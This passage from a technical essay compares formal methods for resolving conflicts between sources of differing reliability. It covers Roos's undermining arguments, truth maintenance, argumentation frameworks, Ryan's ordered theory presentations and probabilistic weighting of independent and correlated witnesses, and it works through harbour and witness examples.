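The customs clerk of the previous section fits this pattern. Let α be the clerk's report that the ship carried no grain, and β the log's entry that it sailed north. The harbour master, who ranks between them, denies both. Suppose the reasoner first notices that the harbour master contradicts the clerk, and withdraws the clerk's report. Later she notices that the log contradicts the harbour master, and withdraws the harbour master's report. Now nothing contradicts the clerk, so she should restore his report. If withdrawals were permanent, the result would depend on which contradiction she noticed first.

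Undermining arguments solve this because they are conditional. The two in this case are {harbour master} ⇏ clerk and {log} ⇏ harbour master. The reasoner keeps both and looks for a set of premisses that agrees with them. For any set S of premisses, let Out(S) contain each premiss φ for which there is an undermining argument P ⇏ φ with all of P in S. These are the premisses that someone who believed S would have to withdraw. The set Δ of premisses to believe must then satisfy

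> Δ = Σ \ Out(Δ)

where \ means "without". In other words, if we assume the premisses in Δ and withdraw whatever they undermine, we must end up with Δ again. Mathematicians call such a set a *fixed point*. No argument undermines the log, so Δ must contain it, which leaves four candidates:

| Candidate for Δ | Premisses it undermines | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| log, harbour master, clerk | harbour master, clerk | log |
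| log, harbour master | harbour master, clerk | log |
| log | harbour master | log, clerk |
| log, clerk | harbour master | log, clerk |

Only the last candidate matches what remains, so the reasoner believes the log and the clerk.

Each linear extension has exactly one fixed point, which a simple procedure finds. The procedure starts with all the premisses and goes through them from the most reliable to the least, deleting a premiss if there is an undermining argument against it whose own premisses are all still in the set. Because the premisses of an undermining argument are always more reliable than the one it removes, the procedure has already kept or deleted them, and it never has to undo a deletion. With n undermining arguments and m premisses, it takes at most about n × m steps. One further pass through the supporting arguments gives the *belief set*, which contains the conclusions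 of those arguments whose premisses all remain.

This computation only evaluates the arguments that the reasoner has already derived, for one linear extension. Finding the contradictions is usually harder. The reasoner has a definite belief set at every stage, even if some contradictions remain undiscovered. The reasoner only ever adds arguments, but the belief set can lose members and regain them. Roos uses J. W. Goodwin's name for this, "process non-monotonicity". A logic is non-monotonic if new premisses can cancel old conclusions, and here further reasoning from the same premisses can cancel them too. Once the reasoner has derived all the arguments, the fixed point is the same set that we get by adding the premisses in order of reliability.

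### When no premiss is the least reliable

In a partial ordering, a conflict may have several members that no other member ranks below in reliability. Roos then considers removing each of them separately. These choices are not always independent, as he shows with an example whose premisses are a, b, ¬a and ¬b, ordered only by a ≺ ¬b and b ≺ ¬a.

Suppose a postman says that the bakery was open (a) and the butcher's shut (¬b), and is surer about the butcher's. A milkman says that the butcher's was open (b) and the bakery shut (¬a), and is surer about the bakery. We do not know how the two men compare. If we decide to believe the postman about the bakery, we treat a as more reliable than ¬a. Then the four reports fall into a single line:

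> b ≺ ¬a ≺ a ≺ ¬b

So we must also believe the postman about the butcher's. (The 1992 text of this example says the wrong premiss is removed, and the 2024 text corrects it.) If instead we believe the milkman about the bakery, we can believe either of them about the butcher's.

There are six linear extensions. One leads to {a, ¬b}, one to {¬a, b}, and four to {¬a, ¬b}. None leads to {a, b}, because to believe that both shops were open we would have to prefer each man's less certain statement to the other's more certain one. We can therefore conclude that at least one shop was shut, which we could not do without the ordering. So it helps to know how sure each witness is of his own statements, even if nobody can compare the witnesses. We cannot conclude that both shops were shut, even though four of the six extensions lead to that result, because a conclusion must hold in all of them.

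The inference assumes that all four reports have positions on a single scale of reliability, even if we do not know those positions. Someone who thought the postman was an expert on bakeries and the milkman an expert on butchers might reasonably believe that both shops were open, whatever each man said about his own confidence.

In the harbour example, the three letters can come in six orders, and the other reports have fixed places. The letter denying both illnesses undermines the other two if it comes first of the three, and each of them undermines it if it comes last. The two orders that place it between them need the fixed point. Suppose the report that the captain was ill ranks above the denial and the report that the mate was ill ranks below it. The denial undermines the report about the mate, but the report about the captain undermines the denial, so the report about the mate is restored.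 Four of the six orders therefore keep both reports of illness, and the other two keep the denial. These results are the two preferred subtheories found earlier, so the conclusions are the same.

A reasoner can avoid going through the linear extensions one by one. Roos notes that the reasoner can wait for a contradiction without a single least reliable premiss and only then branch, adding a different comparison to the ordering in each branch. If we knew only that the log is more reliable than the harbour master, the six harbour reports would have 360 linear extensions, but a reasoner who branched only on minimal conflicts would need four branches, two for each of the two conflicts among the letters.

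Roos developed this treatment in stages. His 1987 master's thesis used ranked premisses. Two 1988 reports replaced the ranks with a partial ordering, but left a contradiction unresolved if it had no single least reliable premiss. In 1989 he began to consider every candidate for removal. The conference that published Brewka's *Preferred Subtheories* that year rejected Roos's paper, and he sent it to the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which accepted it with revisions in 1991. He added linear extensions only in the published 1992 version, and they brought his logic close to Brewka's.

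### Truth maintenance systems

Supporting and undermining arguments resemble the records in a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the reasons for each belief so that it can withdraw the belief when those reasons no longer hold. Jon Doyle's 1979 version labels every sentence IN (believed) or OUT (not believed), and a justification can require some sentences to be IN and others to be OUT. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version records the minimal sets of assumptions from which each sentence follows, and lists *nogoods*, sets whose assumptions cannot all be true.

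Roos compares supporting arguments to de Kleer's labels and undermining arguments to nogoods, though the second comparison is looser. In the example of the silent doorbell and the dark lamp, one nogood consists of "the battery is good" and "the bell is good". It means that we cannot assume both, but it does not determine which to give up. If we trust the bell more than the battery, the corresponding undermining argument removes the assumption about the battery. Roos's rules of inference also generate the arguments as they are applied, whereas the justifications in a truth maintenance system are not part of the deduction itself.

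De Kleer's system can be expressed in Roos's logic by writing each justification as an "if … then" premiss and ranking it as more reliable than any assumption. Adding the premisses in order of reliability then produces the largest sets of assumptions that de Kleer's system allows, together with the justifications.

Keeping such records partly remedies the weakness of layered bases in the living-room example, where "the duct is blocked" survived the removal of the plant that had blocked it. If the reasoner derives that sentence from the plant's position, the position is a premiss of its supporting argument, and removing the premiss removes the conclusion. But if someone has also listed "the duct is blocked" as a premiss, it supports itself and stays. The remedy works only if the base contains what the sources reported and leaves out what somebody inferred from it.

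### The link to argumentation frameworks

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed studying arguments without looking at their content. His *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation between them. A *stable extension* is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every argument outside the set. In a section added in 2024, Roos translates his own logic into these terms. An undermining argument P ⇏ φ attacks every argument, of either kind, that has φ among its premisses.

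Roos's framework has exactly one stable extension for each linear extension, whereas some frameworks have several and others have none. This is because if P ⇏ φ attacks Q ⇏ ψ, then φ belongs to Q and is more reliable than ψ. Attacks on undermining arguments therefore go from arguments against more reliable premisses to arguments against less reliable ones, so they cannot form a cycle. We can accept the arguments that nothing attacks, discard whatever they attack, and repeat with those that remain until every argument is accepted or discarded. The accepted arguments give the same premisses and conclusions as the fixed point.

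In 1989, Roos constructed an undermining argument against every least reliable member of a conflict, without using linear extensions. The example of the two shops then has four stable extensions, including one that keeps both a and b. To exclude that extension, we add the preferences implied by its undermining arguments to the original ordering. Keeping a and b implies ¬a ≺ a and ¬b ≺ b, which form a cycle with the original a ≺ ¬b and b ≺ ¬a. Roos ignores any extension with such a cycle. The result is the same as with linear extensions, usually with less work.

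A more cautious method accepts only the *grounded extension*, which one builds in the general case by starting from unattacked arguments and repeatedly adding those that the accepted arguments defend. It can miss conclusions that hold however a tie is resolved. In *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2025) give the example of a university that wants to send someone to conferences A and B and, less urgently, to C. The budget does not allow both A and B, and attending both would leave no time for C. Every preferred subtheory leaves out A or B and includes C. On the usual grounded approach, however, the argument against C relies on going to both A and B. A reply can attack going to A only by relying on going to B, and vice versa. These two replies attack each other, so neither is accepted and C remains in doubt.

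van Berkel and colleagues recover C by letting a reasoner suppose an opponent's premisses for the sake of argument. The reply then commits itself only to the budget: if you go to A, you cannot go to B. They prove that everything in their version of the grounded extension follows from all preferred subtheories, but also give a case in which some of what follows from all preferred subtheories is still missing. Their method is meant for reasoners with limited time, who cannot construct every possible argument or check that each one uses only consistent and necessary premisses.

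### Comparing whole arguments

Later work on structured argumentation, in which arguments are chains of premisses and rules, often compares whole arguments. This requires a way to get from priorities among the parts to priorities among the arguments, and *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) describes two common ones. On the *weakest-link* principle an argument is as strong as its weakest part, and on the *last-link* principle only the last uncertain rule in the chain counts. Suppose a ship that carries mail is flying a yellow flag, and a harbour clerk applies three rules, from weakest to strongest:

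- A ship with a yellow flag has illness aboard.
- A ship that carries mail may leave port.
- A ship with illness aboard may not leave port.

The ship may leave under the weakest-link principle, because the argument for keeping it in port depends on the doubtful rule about flags. It must stay under the last-link principle, because the rule about illness outranks the rule about mail. Young, Modgil and Rodrigues, in *On the Interaction between Logic and Preference in Structured Argumentation*, use abstract rules with the same pattern to show that the weakest-link principle gives different results depending on how one compares two sets of rules. Under the *elitist* comparison, an argument is weaker if it contains a rule ranked below every rule in the other, and the ship may leave. Under the *democratic* comparison, an argument is weaker only if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other,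 and the ship must stay.

For reports, the elitist weakest link seems right, since a conclusion is no better founded than the least reliable report behind it. Roos's logic is similar, because rule 3 removes the least reliable of all the premisses behind a contradiction. The last link suits law better, because lawyers decide between conflicting norms by asking which has the higher authority or is more recent, and the evidence that made each norm applicable is a separate matter.

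Preferences can also be applied to attacks. In most systems, an attack fails if the attacked argument is stronger. *ABA+* (2016) instead reverses the attack, so that if an assumption attacks a more preferred one, the more preferred assumption attacks back. This matters when the original attack ran only one way, because cancelling it would leave two conflicting assumptions with no attack between them. The problem does not arise in Roos's logic, because rule 3 directs every undermining argument at the least reliable premiss.

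### Two limits

The first limit is that default rules also apply backwards, which is how it followed that Sam, who may not drive, has no licence. This backward inference can be unreliable even when the rule itself is reliable. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 adults hold a licence, and 970 of those 990 may drive today, while the other 20 are drunk or banned. The rule that licence holders may drive holds for about 98 per cent of them. But the 30 people who may not drive are those 20 and the 10 without a licence, so inferring that someone who may not drive has no licence is wrong in two-thirds of cases.

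*On resolving conflicts between arguments* (Roos 2022) therefore uses rules that run in only one direction. When they lead to a contradiction, the system constructs an argument against the least preferred of the last rules involved, much as the earlier logic does against a premiss. Considering only the last rules keeps the number of comparisons small. Ten rules form 45 pairs, whereas their subsets form 523,776. If the result should depend on earlier steps in a chain, Roos recommends adding a more specific rule for the exceptional case, which works in principle but requires someone to foresee the exception.

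The other limit is that the number of belief sets can grow exponentially when there are many contradictions and few comparisons. For example, twenty separate pairs of contradictory reports, with no ordering between the reports, produce 2²⁰ belief sets, or more than a million.

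## Ordered theory presentations: keeping what is left of a rejected sentence

Roos's logic and the rules for layered bases keep or reject each premiss as a whole, so they discard the harbour master's claim about the grain along with his claim about the course. In Ryan's 1991 system, a sentence that conflicts with a more reliable one is weakened only as much as the conflict requires, and what remains of it is still used to draw conclusions.

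Ryan achieves this by ranking situations instead of selecting premisses. An *atom* is a single letter, such as a or b, used to build the reports, and a *situation* makes each atom either true or false. The harbour example has five atoms and therefore 32 situations. We rank the situations once for each report, by how much of that report is true in them, and then combine the rankings according to the reliability of the sources. We accept whatever is true in every situation that no other situation outranks. Rodrigues, d'Avila Garcez and Russo, in *Reasoning about Requirements Evolution using Clustered Belief Revision*, point out that Ryan resolves conflicts this way without changing the specification. Rintanen, in *Lexicographic priorities in default logic*, sets out Ryan's definitions in full to translate them into default logic.

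### Places for sentences

An ordered theory presentation is a triple ⟨X, ≤, F⟩, where X is a set of places, ≤ is a partial ordering of the places, and F assigns a sentence to each place. In Ryan's notation, more reliable places are lower, so y ≤ x means that y is x itself or a place more reliable than x.

Because the ordering applies to places, the same sentence can occur at two of them. Suppose a pilot and a cook both report fog, while a stoker and a porter both deny it. The pilot is more reliable than the stoker and the cook is more reliable than the porter, but we know of no other comparisons. We can conclude that there was fog, because the pilot's report outweighs the stoker's denial and the cook's outweighs the porter's. Without the cook's report, nothing would outweigh the porter's denial and the question would stay open.

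Repetition helps here only because the two witnesses outrank different opponents. If none of the four were comparable, a third witness to the fog would make no difference, since the number of witnesses alone has no effect in this system.

### What counts as part of a sentence

To keep part of a sentence, we need to know what its parts are. Not every classical consequence can count as a part. For example, "the ship sailed north or the king is dead" follows from "the ship sailed north", but someone who reports the ship's course has said nothing about the king. Ryan excludes such consequences by looking at how the truth of a sentence depends on each atom.

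A sentence is *monotonic* in an atom if changing that atom from false to true, while leaving the other atoms unchanged, never makes the sentence false. It is *anti-monotonic* in the atom if changing the atom from true to false never makes the sentence false. For example, p ∧ q is monotonic in both p and q and anti-monotonic in neither. "If p then q" is anti-monotonic in p and monotonic in q. If a sentence does not depend on an atom, it is both monotonic and anti-monotonic in it, because changing the atom cannot make the sentence false.

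> A sentence ψ is a *natural consequence* of φ if ψ follows from φ in classical logic, ψ is monotonic in every atom in which φ is monotonic, and ψ is anti-monotonic in every atom in which φ is anti-monotonic.

The sentences p, q and p ∨ q all follow from p ∧ q. All three are monotonic in both atoms, since making p or q true can never make any of them false, so they count as natural consequences of p ∧ q. "If p then q" also follows but does not count, because it becomes false if p becomes true while q is false. Apart from tautologies and rewordings, the only other natural consequence is p ∧ q itself.

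But p ∨ q is not a natural consequence of p alone. Since p does not depend on q, it is anti-monotonic in q, but p ∨ q is not, because when p is false, changing q from true to false makes p ∨ q false. In general, a natural consequence can depend only on atoms that the original sentence depends on.

The step from p to p ∨ q is the second line of the proof of explosion. Suppose a more reliable source denies p. If p ∨ q counted as part of the rejected report, we would try to keep it, and from p ∨ q and ¬p we would infer q. A mistaken report that a ship sailed north would then count as evidence that the king is dead, and equally that he is alive, since it entails both "the ship sailed north or the king is dead" and "the ship sailed north or the king is alive".

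### Comparing two situations

We can now compare situations by a single sentence. Situation N is *at least as good as* situation M by the sentence φ if N satisfies every natural consequence of φ that M satisfies. It is *better* if, in addition, M is not at least as good as N. For the harbour master's report, ¬a ∧ b, there are four cases:

| Course and cargo | Natural consequences satisfied, apart from tautologies |
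|---|---|
| Not north, grain | ¬a ∧ b, ¬a, b, ¬a ∨ b |
| Not north, no grain | ¬a, ¬a ∨ b |
| North, grain | b, ¬a ∨ b |
| North, no grain | none |

The top row is the best case and the bottom row is the worst. The middle two rows are incomparable, because each satisfies a different half of the report.

The comparisons by single sentences combine as follows:

> N is at least as good as M overall if, for every place x whose sentence does not make N at least as good as M, there is a more reliable place y whose sentence makes N better than M.

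N can be at least as good as M overall even if it does worse than M, or is incomparable with it, by some reports, as long as N does better by a more reliable report in each case. N *beats* M if N is at least as good as M overall and M is not at least as good as N. The conclusions are the sentences that hold in all unbeaten situations. With finitely many atoms, there is always at least one such situation. With infinitely many, every situation might be beaten by another, but Ryan shows that this cannot happen if the logic is compact, which means that a set of sentences is consistent whenever all its finite subsets are.

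Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, studies sequences of revisions in which later information has priority over earlier information. Liberatore's comparison of situations is cruder than Ryan's, because it considers only whether each sentence is true or false in them. Repeating a sentence at a lower priority, or adding its negation there, therefore makes no difference. In Ryan's system the repetition is also redundant, but the negation may not be. Suppose a customs officer reports that a ship did not carry both grain and coal, and a less reliable docker reports that it carried both. On Liberatore's comparison, the docker's report makes no difference, because it is false in every situation that agrees with the officer's. In Ryan's system, it still favours situations with one of the two cargoes over the situation with neither. We therefore conclude that the ship carried either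 grain or coal, which keeps the part p ∨ q of the docker's p ∧ q.

### The harbour example

Each of the six harbour reports has its own place, and the places are partially ordered by rank. The three letters have equal rank, so we leave them uncompared.

If the ship did not sail north in some situation, changing only that fact gives a new situation that fits the log better and the harbour master's report worse. The log is more reliable, so the new situation beats the old one. Therefore, the ship sailed north in every unbeaten situation.

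A situation in which the ship sailed north with grain beats one that differs only in having no grain. The two are equal by the log. The one with grain is better by the harbour master's report, because b and ¬a ∨ b are true in it, whereas no part of the report is true in the other. None of the other reports mentions grain. Similarly, a situation with fog beats one that differs only in having no fog, because of the fisherman's report.

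Four situations remain, in all of which the ship sailed north with grain and there was fog. They differ in who was ill:

| Who was ill | "The captain was ill" | "The mate was ill" | "Neither was ill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | true | true | no part true |
| Only the captain | true | false | true of the mate |
| Only the mate | false | true | true of the captain |
| Neither | false | false | wholly true |

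None of the four situations beats another, so all four are unbeaten. For example, if both were ill instead of only the captain, the second letter would be true, but no part of the third would still be true. A more reliable source cannot settle the matter, because the other sources do not mention the crew's health.

We conclude that the ship sailed north, that it carried grain, and that there was fog. None of the systems considered so far let us conclude that it carried grain. But preferred subtheories implied that the captain was ill if and only if the mate was. We can no longer conclude this, because the situation in which only the captain was ill is unbeaten, so neither system is stronger than the other.

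The two differences have the same cause. Preferred subtheories exclude the case of a single sick officer because they give the letter denying both illnesses no credit unless it is wholly true. If only the captain was ill, they keep just the letter about him, although they could have kept the letter about the mate too. Ryan's comparison gives the denial credit for being right about the mate, just as it gives the harbour master credit for the grain. A reasoner who accepts partial credit in one case has to accept it in the other. The loss is small, since no letter-writer claimed that the two men's health went together.

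We can isolate the role of natural consequence by keeping Ryan's rule for combining rankings and changing only how we compare situations by a single sentence:

| We compare situations by | We conclude |
|---|---|
| whether the sentence is true | north, fog, both ill or both well |
| all its classical consequences | north |
| its natural consequences | north, grain, fog |

The all-or-nothing comparison in the top row gives the same conclusions as preferred subtheories, and the middle row gives the same conclusions as cut-off inference. Counting more consequences leaves us with fewer conclusions because, for any situation in which the harbour master's report is false, we can construct a classical consequence of the report that holds in that situation and in no other in which the report is false. This consequence has the form "either the report is true or things are exactly like this". So no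 two situations in which the ship sailed north are comparable by the harbour master's report. The fisherman ranks too low to decide between them, so we lose the conclusion about the fog. Natural consequence avoids this by excluding consequences about the weather or the crew.

### Rules with exceptions

Ryan's (1992) *Representing Defaults as Sentences with Reduced Priority* treats a default as an ordinary sentence placed low in the ordering, as in Brewka's system, but an exception need not cancel all of it. Suppose the default is "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies and has wings". We place above it the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds, and the rule that Tweety does not fly if Tweety is a penguin.

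Preferred subtheories drop the whole rule about birds, so we can no longer conclude that Tweety has wings. To keep that conclusion, we would have to write separate rules for flight and wings, as in the earlier version of the example. In Ryan's system, "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety has wings" is a natural consequence of the combined rule. It doesn't conflict with anything ranked above it, so we conclude that Tweety is a flightless bird with wings. Whoever writes the rules doesn't need to foresee which of a bird's usual properties will have exceptions.

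For the same reason, the conclusions are the same whether a source lists several simple facts in one sentence or reports them in separate sentences at the same place in the ordering. In Ryan's system, the earlier bases {o, ¬o ∧ l} and {o, ¬o, l} both yield the conclusion that the lamp is lit, whereas only the second does if we use maximal consistent subsets.

### Sentences that do not divide well

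The advantage depends on the form of the sentence. "If p then q" is false for only one of the four combinations of truth values of p and q. Any weaker sentence about p and q alone would be true in that case too, which would make it a tautology. A simple conditional therefore has no smaller part to keep, and neither does a simple "or" sentence.

Many rules have this form. Rodrigues and colleagues give an example from an office lighting system, in which a man returns to his office to fetch a briefcase during a fire alarm. One rule turns on the default lighting when someone enters, while a safety rule requires darkness once the alarm has been sounding for a set time. They leave the priorities to the user and try five orderings of the rules. Their method withdraws the rule about entering under three of these, withdraws a safety rule under another, and leaves that choice open under the fifth.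 When it withdraws the rule about entering, it withdraws the whole rule, and natural consequence could not have preserved any of it.

"If and only if" causes a more serious problem. Consider three reports about a ship's forward and aft holds, from the most reliable to the least:

1. A customs officer reports that exactly one of the holds was full.
2. The mate reports that the forward hold was full if and only if the aft hold was.
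3. A docker reports that the forward hold was full.

The mate contradicts the customs officer, so preferred subtheories skip the mate's report. They accept the docker's, which nobody contradicts, and we conclude that only the forward hold was full. We cannot conclude this in Ryan's system. The mate's sentence is neither monotonic nor anti-monotonic in either atom, so the definition excludes none of its classical consequences about the two holds. If only the forward hold was full, the consequence "if the aft hold was full, the forward hold was" is true and its converse is false. If only the aft hold was full, the first is false and the converse is true. The two situations are therefore incomparable under the mate's report, and the docker's report cannot decide between them because he ranks below the mate.

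This is the drowning effect on a small scale. The docker's report is a free premiss, but we lose it because a false report ranked above it has true parts that support different conclusions. Ryan's system avoids this when reports list simple facts, as in the harbour example, but does so less reliably when they state how facts depend on one another.

### Priority without sentences

The rule for combining comparisons is the same wherever they come from. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002) study it in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* as a general way of merging orderings, and call any such combination a *priority operator*. The rule generalises lexicographic order, which is used in dictionaries and in counting inference, to criteria that may not all be comparable.

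They show that it is the only rule that satisfies certain natural conditions, similar to Kenneth Arrow's for voting. One of Arrow's conditions is that the collective comparison of two options should depend only on how the individuals compare those two. He proved that, for three or more options, no way of combining voters' rankings satisfies all his conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. A priority ordering builds in this kind of inequality. A source at the top prevails wherever it ranks one situation above another, and the sources below matter where it ranks them equally. Such inequality is hard to defend in an election, but it is reasonable when sources differ in reliability, as a radar log and a letter do.

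Andréka and colleagues also show that two operators are enough to express any priority ordering, and they give a complete set of equations for calculating with them. The operator "but" gives one ordering priority over another, and "on the other hand" combines two orderings as equals. Suppose the pilot outranks both the stoker and the porter, the cook outranks only the porter, and there are no other comparisons. These four do not form layers, but we can still build the combination. We give the pilot priority over the stoker, give the pilot and the cook together priority over the porter, and then combine the two results as equals. The pilot's ordering occurs twice in this construction, but the repetition does not affect the result.

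The same structure appears in the study of preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), Alice judges houses by cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. If two houses are both within her budget and neither is of high quality, she prefers the one in the better neighbourhood. The entry also describes extensions that allow partially ordered criteria, and reports that this two-layer approach, which derives preferences from ordered reasons, has become standard.

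Evidence logics, which describe how someone forms beliefs from several pieces of evidence, have brought priority operators back to the problem of conflicting sources. Earlier evidence logics assumed that each piece of evidence divides the possible situations into good and bad candidates, and that all evidence is equally reliable. *Evidence Logics with Relational Evidence* (Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman, 2017) drops both assumptions. A piece of evidence may rank the situations in any number of grades, or leave some uncompared. In one example, situations where two claims are both true rank highest and those where neither is true rank lowest. The two kinds of situation where only one claim is true rank in between and are not compared with each other. Ryan ranks situations by p ∧ q in the same way.

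Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman's main example is a patient with a cough, no fever and an inconclusive allergy test. She consults an intern, a family doctor and an allergist, who each rank asthma, allergy, a cold and flu by how well they explain the symptoms. She comes to believe that she has an allergy if she gives the allergist priority over the family doctor and the family doctor priority over the intern, but not if she trusts all three equally. The doctors don't have to assert sentences that could be true or false, so the method can use a source who says only that one explanation is more plausible than another. Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman also give a complete set of axioms for reasoning about beliefs formed in this way.

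*Priority Merge and Intersection Modalities* (Christoff, Gratzl and Roy, 2021) compares the priority rule with pooling by intersection, which counts one situation as at least as good as another only if every source's ranking does. Intersection does not use reliability. If we apply it to Ryan's rankings in the harbour example, we still conclude that the ship carried grain and that there was fog, because no report's ranking places a situation higher for lacking either. We can no longer decide the ship's course, which is the only one of Ryan's three conclusions that requires the radar log to be more reliable than the harbour master.

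## Weighing reports by probability: many weak sources against one strong source

In the ordered systems, a more reliable source overrides any number of less reliable ones. Roos defends this by returning to the example of sight and hearing, arguing that what we see is normally a better guide to an object's position than what we hear, however many people heard the object somewhere else. The rival view is that which source we should believe depends on how many people heard the object elsewhere and how often each of them is right.

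### Adding up the evidence

Let X be a yes-or-no claim, such as that a ship passed west of a lighthouse. Before hearing from anyone, we think X is as likely to be true as false. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time says that X is true, and two others, each right 70 per cent of the time, say that it is false. Suppose that the sources err *independently*, meaning that, whether or not X is true, a mistake by one source does not change the chance that another is wrong.

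If X is true, the first source is right and both the others are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If X is false, the first source is wrong and the others are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. X and its denial were equally likely at the start, so the probability of X is now 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or about 0.62. The same calculation for other numbers of deniers gives:

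| Sources denying X | Probability of X |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.23 |

A reasoner who follows the priority ordering keeps X in every row. X is still more likely true than false with two deniers, but not with three, and with ten its probability is about one in 500.

A convenient way to do the sum is to give each source a weight. If a source is right with probability p, its odds of being right are p / (1 − p), and its weight is the logarithm of those odds:

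> w = ln (p / (1 − p))

We add the weights of the sources that affirm X, subtract the weights of those that deny it, and believe X if the result is positive. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.85. Two of the weaker sources have a combined weight of 1.69, so they don't outweigh the stronger one, but three have a combined weight of 2.54 and do.

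Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other way of turning the reports into a yes or a no has a lower probability of error than this rule, provided the sources are independent, we know their reliabilities, and X starts out as likely as not. For each combination of reports, the rule chooses the answer that makes the combination more likely, so no other rule can do better on any of them.

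With one strong source and three weak ones, the gain over priority is small. The strong source alone is right 90 per cent of the time and the weighted vote 91 per cent, because the vote departs from the strong source only when all three others disagree with it. But the gain grows with the number of sources. Twenty-one independent sources that are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 97 per cent of the time, so ignoring the strong source and counting the others would be more accurate than following the strong source alone. Condorcet described this effect in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his two conclusions, that larger groups are more reliable and that huge ones are practically infallible, have shaped the field and remain controversial.

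Roos takes the reliability ordering to mean that when two premisses conflict, the less reliable one is more likely to be wrong. He infers that many unreliable sources cannot overrule a reliable one, but this does not follow. In our example, the ordering is correct for every pair, since the strong source has a 0.79 probability of being right when it conflicts with only one of the others. But when all three deny X, each is more likely to be right than the strong source. Roos's logic treats the disagreement as three separate conflicts, each between the strong source and one denier, and decides each in favour of the strong source without ever comparing it with all three together.

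### Sources that make the same mistake

Roos's example is better than his general argument. He points out that reflections and the limited speed of sound can make an object seem to be where it is not. The sound of an airliner three kilometres away takes about nine seconds to arrive, and in that time the airliner flies about two kilometres, so everybody nearby who locates it by sound makes the same mistake.

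The calculation above multiplied by 0.3 for each mistaken denier, which is correct only if they err independently. If the three deniers repeat one another, the factor should appear once. We then compare 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 with 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the probability of X returns to 0.79, its value with one denier.

Listeners are usually between these extremes, since each judges the sound separately but the sound itself may be misleading. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, study this structure in courtrooms and expert panels. Jurors observe a shared body of evidence rather than the crime itself, so their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. Dietrich and List show that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than 1.

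Suppose a watchman who is right 90 per cent of the time sees a ship to the west of the lighthouse, while villagers hear its horn from the east. There is a 20 per cent chance that a cliff reflects the sound and makes it seem to come from the wrong side. Each villager judges the apparent direction correctly five times out of six, independently of the others. A single villager is then right about the ship 70 per cent of the time, exactly like the weak sources above, but additional villagers make much less difference:

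| Villagers who say "east" | Probability of "west" if they err independently | Probability of "west" if an echo may mislead them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| A very large majority | close to 0 | 0.69 |

A large crowd can establish which side the sound seemed to come from, but not whether there was an echo. The probability that the ship was to the west, the watchman was right and there was an echo is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability that it was to the east, he was wrong and there was no echo is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so west is more likely. In general, the watchman's report outweighs those of any number of villagers if the chance that they all share an error is greater than the chance that he is wrong (here 10 per cent). If the chance of an echo were only 5 per cent, a large enough crowd would reduce the probability of "west" to 0.32.

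Roos is therefore right about many cases of sight against hearing, but the reason is the chance of a shared error, which the ordering does not represent. The ordering would rank thirty villagers below the watchman whether they had all heard the same echo or had each seen the ship from a different boat.

The villagers' errors become independent if we consider the situations with and without an echo separately. But when there is an echo, each villager is right about the ship only 30 times in 180, or one time in six, so a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) argues that this tension between assuming that voters are independent and assuming that they are competent is general.

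Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, suggests how to handle a shared error. Two friends, Betty and Sally, each say that they heard a burglar enter the house, but both might have mistaken a dog for a burglar. Because of this, we cannot combine their reports as independent evidence. If we treat the presence of a dog as a separate question with its own evidence, we can then treat the friends' reliabilities as independent. The calculation for the villagers handled the echo in the same way. This method works only if someone has thought of the possible source of shared error, such as the echo or the dog.

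Roos also objects that probabilities of error have no meaning here, because errors depend on the context and we usually cannot predict the relevant factors. A fixed figure of 70 per cent for hearing would indeed be too high in a valley full of echoes and too low in an open field. But Roos's own interpretation of the ordering compares probabilities of error, so he cannot reject them altogether. A more defensible version of his objection is that a comparison can hold in every context even if the figures vary. If sight is better than hearing in both the valley and the field, we can be surer of the ordering than of any numbers. But that ordering only ranks one person's sight above one person's hearing. Whether one person's sight is also better than the hearing of thirty people depends on the size of the difference and on whether the thirty share their errors.

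### When priority and probability agree

Even with independent sources, the two methods can give the same answers. Let the sources have weights w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ, all positive, which means that each is right more often than wrong. On a single yes-or-no question, priority follows the most reliable source that answers it. Adding up the weights always gives the same result, whichever sources answer and whatever they say, if and only if each weight exceeds the sum of all lower ones:

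> wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + … + wₙ, for every i from 1 to n − 1

If the condition holds, the most reliable source that answers prevails even when all those below it disagree. If it fails for some i, consider a question that source i and all the sources below it answer, with source i on one side and the rest on the other. Priority follows source i, but its weight is not greater than theirs, so adding up the weights produces a tie or the opposite answer. (If every source answered every question, the condition would matter only for i = 1, since the other sources would never decide anything.)

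Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying odds, so each source's odds of being right must exceed the product of the odds of all the sources below it. This is a demanding condition. Here is a set of five sources that just meets it:

| Source | How often it is right | Odds | Product of the odds below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.6% | 249 | 219 |
| Second | 94% | 15.7 | 14 |
| Third | 80% | 4 | 3.5 |
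| Fourth | 70% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 60% | 1.5 | |

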